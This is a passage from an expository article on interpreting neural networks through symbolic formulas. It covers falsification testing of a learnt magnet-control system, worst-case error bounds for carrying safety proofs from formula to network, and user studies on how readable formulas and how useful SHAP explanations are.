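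This shows that an ordinary transformer can represent forces, but it doesn't show that anyone could have extracted the law without already knowing it. The researchers had to decide in advance which quantities the regressions would look for, and a network doesn't necessarily use every quantity that can be read from it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues themselves regard extracting simple laws from large black-box models as an unsolved problem. Even a formula that closely matches a network has to pass tests against new measurements before it can support a claim about the world.

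### Transferring a safety check to the network

Formulas are much easier to analyse than networks, but showing that a formula is safe does not prove that the network it came from is safe too. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) uses formulas without assuming this. Its test system is a magnet that floats above a coil, with a neural network controlling the magnet's position. One requirement is that the magnet settles again within two seconds after straying too far from its target.

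Their method looks for a violation in a loop:

1. Run the real system and record its motion.
2. Train a second network to predict how the motion changes from moment to moment.
3. Distil that network into a formula with a complexity below 30.
4. Search for control inputs that make the formula violate the requirement.
5. Try those inputs on the real system. If it doesn't violate the requirement, add the new recording to the data and start again.

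Step 5 is essential because distillation adds error, so some violations exist only in the formula. With this step, a bad formula wastes an experiment but can't produce a false alarm. For two of the three requirements, the method found a real violation in all ten runs, within at most four rounds. For the third, it found one in six runs and none in the other four within the ten-experiment limit. The six successes prove that violations existed, so a failed search is not evidence of safety.

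To transfer a proof of safety, one needs a bound on the worst error. Let N be the network, s the formula and L a limit that the output must not exceed. If

|N(x) − s(x)| ≤ ε and s(x) ≤ L − ε for every x in the region of interest,

then N(x) ≤ L throughout that region. The test function never exceeds 2 when its inputs lie between −1 and 1. If the limit is 2.1, the proof carries over to any network that stays within 0.1 of the formula.

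A small average error doesn't guarantee that a formula matches the network everywhere. Suppose the two are equal except in a cube with sides of 0.02, where the network outputs 10. The cube takes up a millionth of the input space, so the formula's R² against the network is still about 0.9995, and the chance that a million random tests all miss the cube is more than a third. Checks on slopes need a separate bound on the slope error.

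For a large network, finding ε may be as hard as checking the network directly, in which case the formula offers no shortcut. KANs are easier because each replaced curve has only one input, so a program can compare the curve with its named function over the whole range. Liu, Chatzi and Lai use a two-step argument in their proofs that also works here. The error after an outer function is at most the error of its own replacement plus its steepest slope times the error in its input. In the three-node network for the test function, suppose every replacement is off by at most 0.01:

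| Hidden node | Largest error in the sum | Steepest outer slope | Largest error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.03 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.03 |
| x3 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.03 |

The formula is therefore within about 0.09 of the KAN everywhere, which is just enough for the limit of 2.1. In deeper networks the slopes multiply, so the bound can quickly become too loose to use.

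Formulas for systems that change over time are harder still to trust, because small errors can grow. If a formula's rates of change are off by at most ε, and K measures how strongly the rates depend on the current state, the predicted state can be off by as much as (ε/K)·(exp(K·t) − 1) after t seconds. With ε = 0.01 and K = 1, the error can reach 0.19 after three seconds and about 2 × 10¹⁵ after 40 seconds, roughly the time covered by two of the magnet requirements. Actual errors are usually far smaller, and Kötz and colleagues found that their formulas tracked the motion well. But their most accurate formula for the rates of change, with a complexity of 30, predicted whole paths less accurately than one with a complexity of 23.

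### Whether people can read the formula

Experiments confirm that long formulas are hard to grasp, but their results on nested functions conflict. In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), 20 people looked at each of 25 expressions for ten seconds and then wrote it down from memory. All 20 correctly reproduced 0.2·t + u·y, which has seven nodes, as many as x1·x2 + x3·x3. No more than two people reproduced any one of the four expressions with 16 or more nodes. Nesting alone caused little difficulty, since 19 people reproduced exp(√(log(t²))).

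The task tests memory more than understanding. Only one person could reproduce a weighted sum of five variables, each with a different coefficient, but anyone who knows basic algebra can follow such a sum. LIME explanations have the same form.

A survey by Marco Virgolin and three co-authors, for *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tested understanding more directly. Its 334 respondents answered 2,672 questions about randomly generated formulas. Some asked for the output or the graph, and others asked about properties, such as whether the output could become negative. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence and fitted a linear model to the result, in percent:

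score = 79.1 − 0.2·(nodes) − 0.5·(operations) − 3.4·(non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5·(direct nestings of one such operation in another).

The test function, written as x1·x2 + x3·x3, scores 76.2. Adding another input with a plus sign lowers the score by 0.9 points. Applying a sine lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the sine directly encloses or sits inside another such function. One nested function lowers the score almost as much as ten additions. SymTorch counts a sine as three nodes by default, which probably understates how much harder the sine makes a formula.

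The exact coefficients deserve little weight. The researchers grouped the answers into only 73 data points, and the model explained about 55 percent of the variance in points not used to fit it. The respondents came from universities, Twitter and a mathematics forum, so they were probably better at algebra than most people. The variables in the formulas also stood for nothing, whereas a physicist may recognise a long formula at once because its parts are familiar. Wetzel notes that people make complicated expressions manageable by abbreviating repeated parts.

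Readability also varies between people. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), 61 participants repeatedly chose the more interpretable of two formulas during a search. A small neural network learned each person's preferences and used them to guide the search. The learned preferences could differ greatly between participants, who tended to prefer the resulting formulas to those from a search that used a standard measure of interpretability. However, this doesn't prove that they understood the formulas they preferred.

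In the largest of these studies, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to calculate a model's prediction by hand and then say what would happen if an input changed slightly. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Participants did better with decision trees and logistic regression than with even very small neural networks. Slack and colleagues also cite experiments by Lage and colleagues with 900 participants, in which more complex sets of rules slowed people down but had no significant effect on accuracy.

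### User studies of SHAP

SHAP scores take less effort to read than a formula, but most of the user studies found little or no benefit. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports the most favourable result. Researchers showed 34 people a small decision tree for disease risk and asked them to divide the credit between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives. This suggests that people would accept the equal scores for x1 and x2 in the test function, but it isn't evidence that the scores would help them make better decisions.

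Tests of actual decisions were less encouraging. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found that SHAP affected how people reasoned about alerts but may not be very useful on its own. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used placebo explanations as a control and found that real attributions helped only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions.

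In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), people understood SHAP explanations less well for cases close to the decision boundary, where an explanation often matters most. Seeing misclassified cases and counterfactuals helped them predict the model's behaviour, especially with LIME. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), some experts interviewed about explanations under the GDPR found a SHAP plot helpful, while others called it uninformative or possibly misleading.

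In the most thorough study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with either one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation. None of the versions improved the reviewers' performance, but the explanations made them more confident. Common measures of explanation quality, such as how faithful the scores were or how few inputs they highlighted, did not predict whether people found the explanations clear or useful.

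These studies don't show that formulas work better, because none of them gave people a formula for one group of cases and SHAP or LIME scores for another, with the same model and task. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues came close unintentionally, since one of their two kinds of model was logistic regression, which is already a formula. Their reviewers saw its predictions and Shapley values but not the formula. Adding a condition that showed the formula would have provided the comparison. Formulas might well also raise confidence without improving decisions, because an equation can look more authoritative than a bar chart.

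### Many inputs, images and text

Most of the successful formulas so far have used few inputs. More inputs make the search harder, because a formula with four places for inputs can be filled in 81 ways with three inputs and in about 380 billion ways with the 784 pixels of a small image. They also make learning harder. For functions with two derivatives and no other known structure, the squared error of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4 + d)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, ten times as much data cuts this error by only about a third.

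Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that a KAN can avoid this slowdown. Its error falls roughly as n^(−4/5), where n is the number of data points, for any number of inputs, so ten times as much data cuts the error by about 84 percent. In their simulations, the KAN's error kept falling quickly with 5, 10 and 20 inputs, while the error of a method that averages nearby data points hardly fell with 20 inputs. But the theorem holds only if the true function is itself a KAN with a fixed number of nodes, as the simulated functions were. It also assumes that the program finds the best possible fit, which ordinary training may not do.

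A large number of inputs is manageable if only a few of them matter. The short formula that Gao and colleagues recovered from 50 inputs uses four, because they built the target to depend on only those. But in an image, hundreds of pixels may matter at once, and a pixel has no fixed meaning, since moving a cat slightly to the left changes which pixels show its ear. Text has a similar problem, because the meaning of the fifth word depends on the words around it. The formulas that replaced some of a language model's layers had inputs with no meaningful names.

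For images, attributions have a clear practical advantage over formulas, because people can look at a highlighted region but can't recognise an object from a formula with hundreds of pixel values. In a study for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to guess what a picture showed from the parts that an explanation method had marked as important. They were right in 82 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the method, and with MorphoSHAP they typically took less than seven seconds. This shows that the regions were recognisable, but not that people could predict the network's mistakes.

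A formula can still be useful for images if another system first turns the image into a few named measurements, such as the diameter of a lesion. The formula can then show exactly how the measurements lead to the diagnosis. The network that measured the lesion remains a black box, and if it makes a mistake, the formula uses the wrong measurement with no sign of an error.
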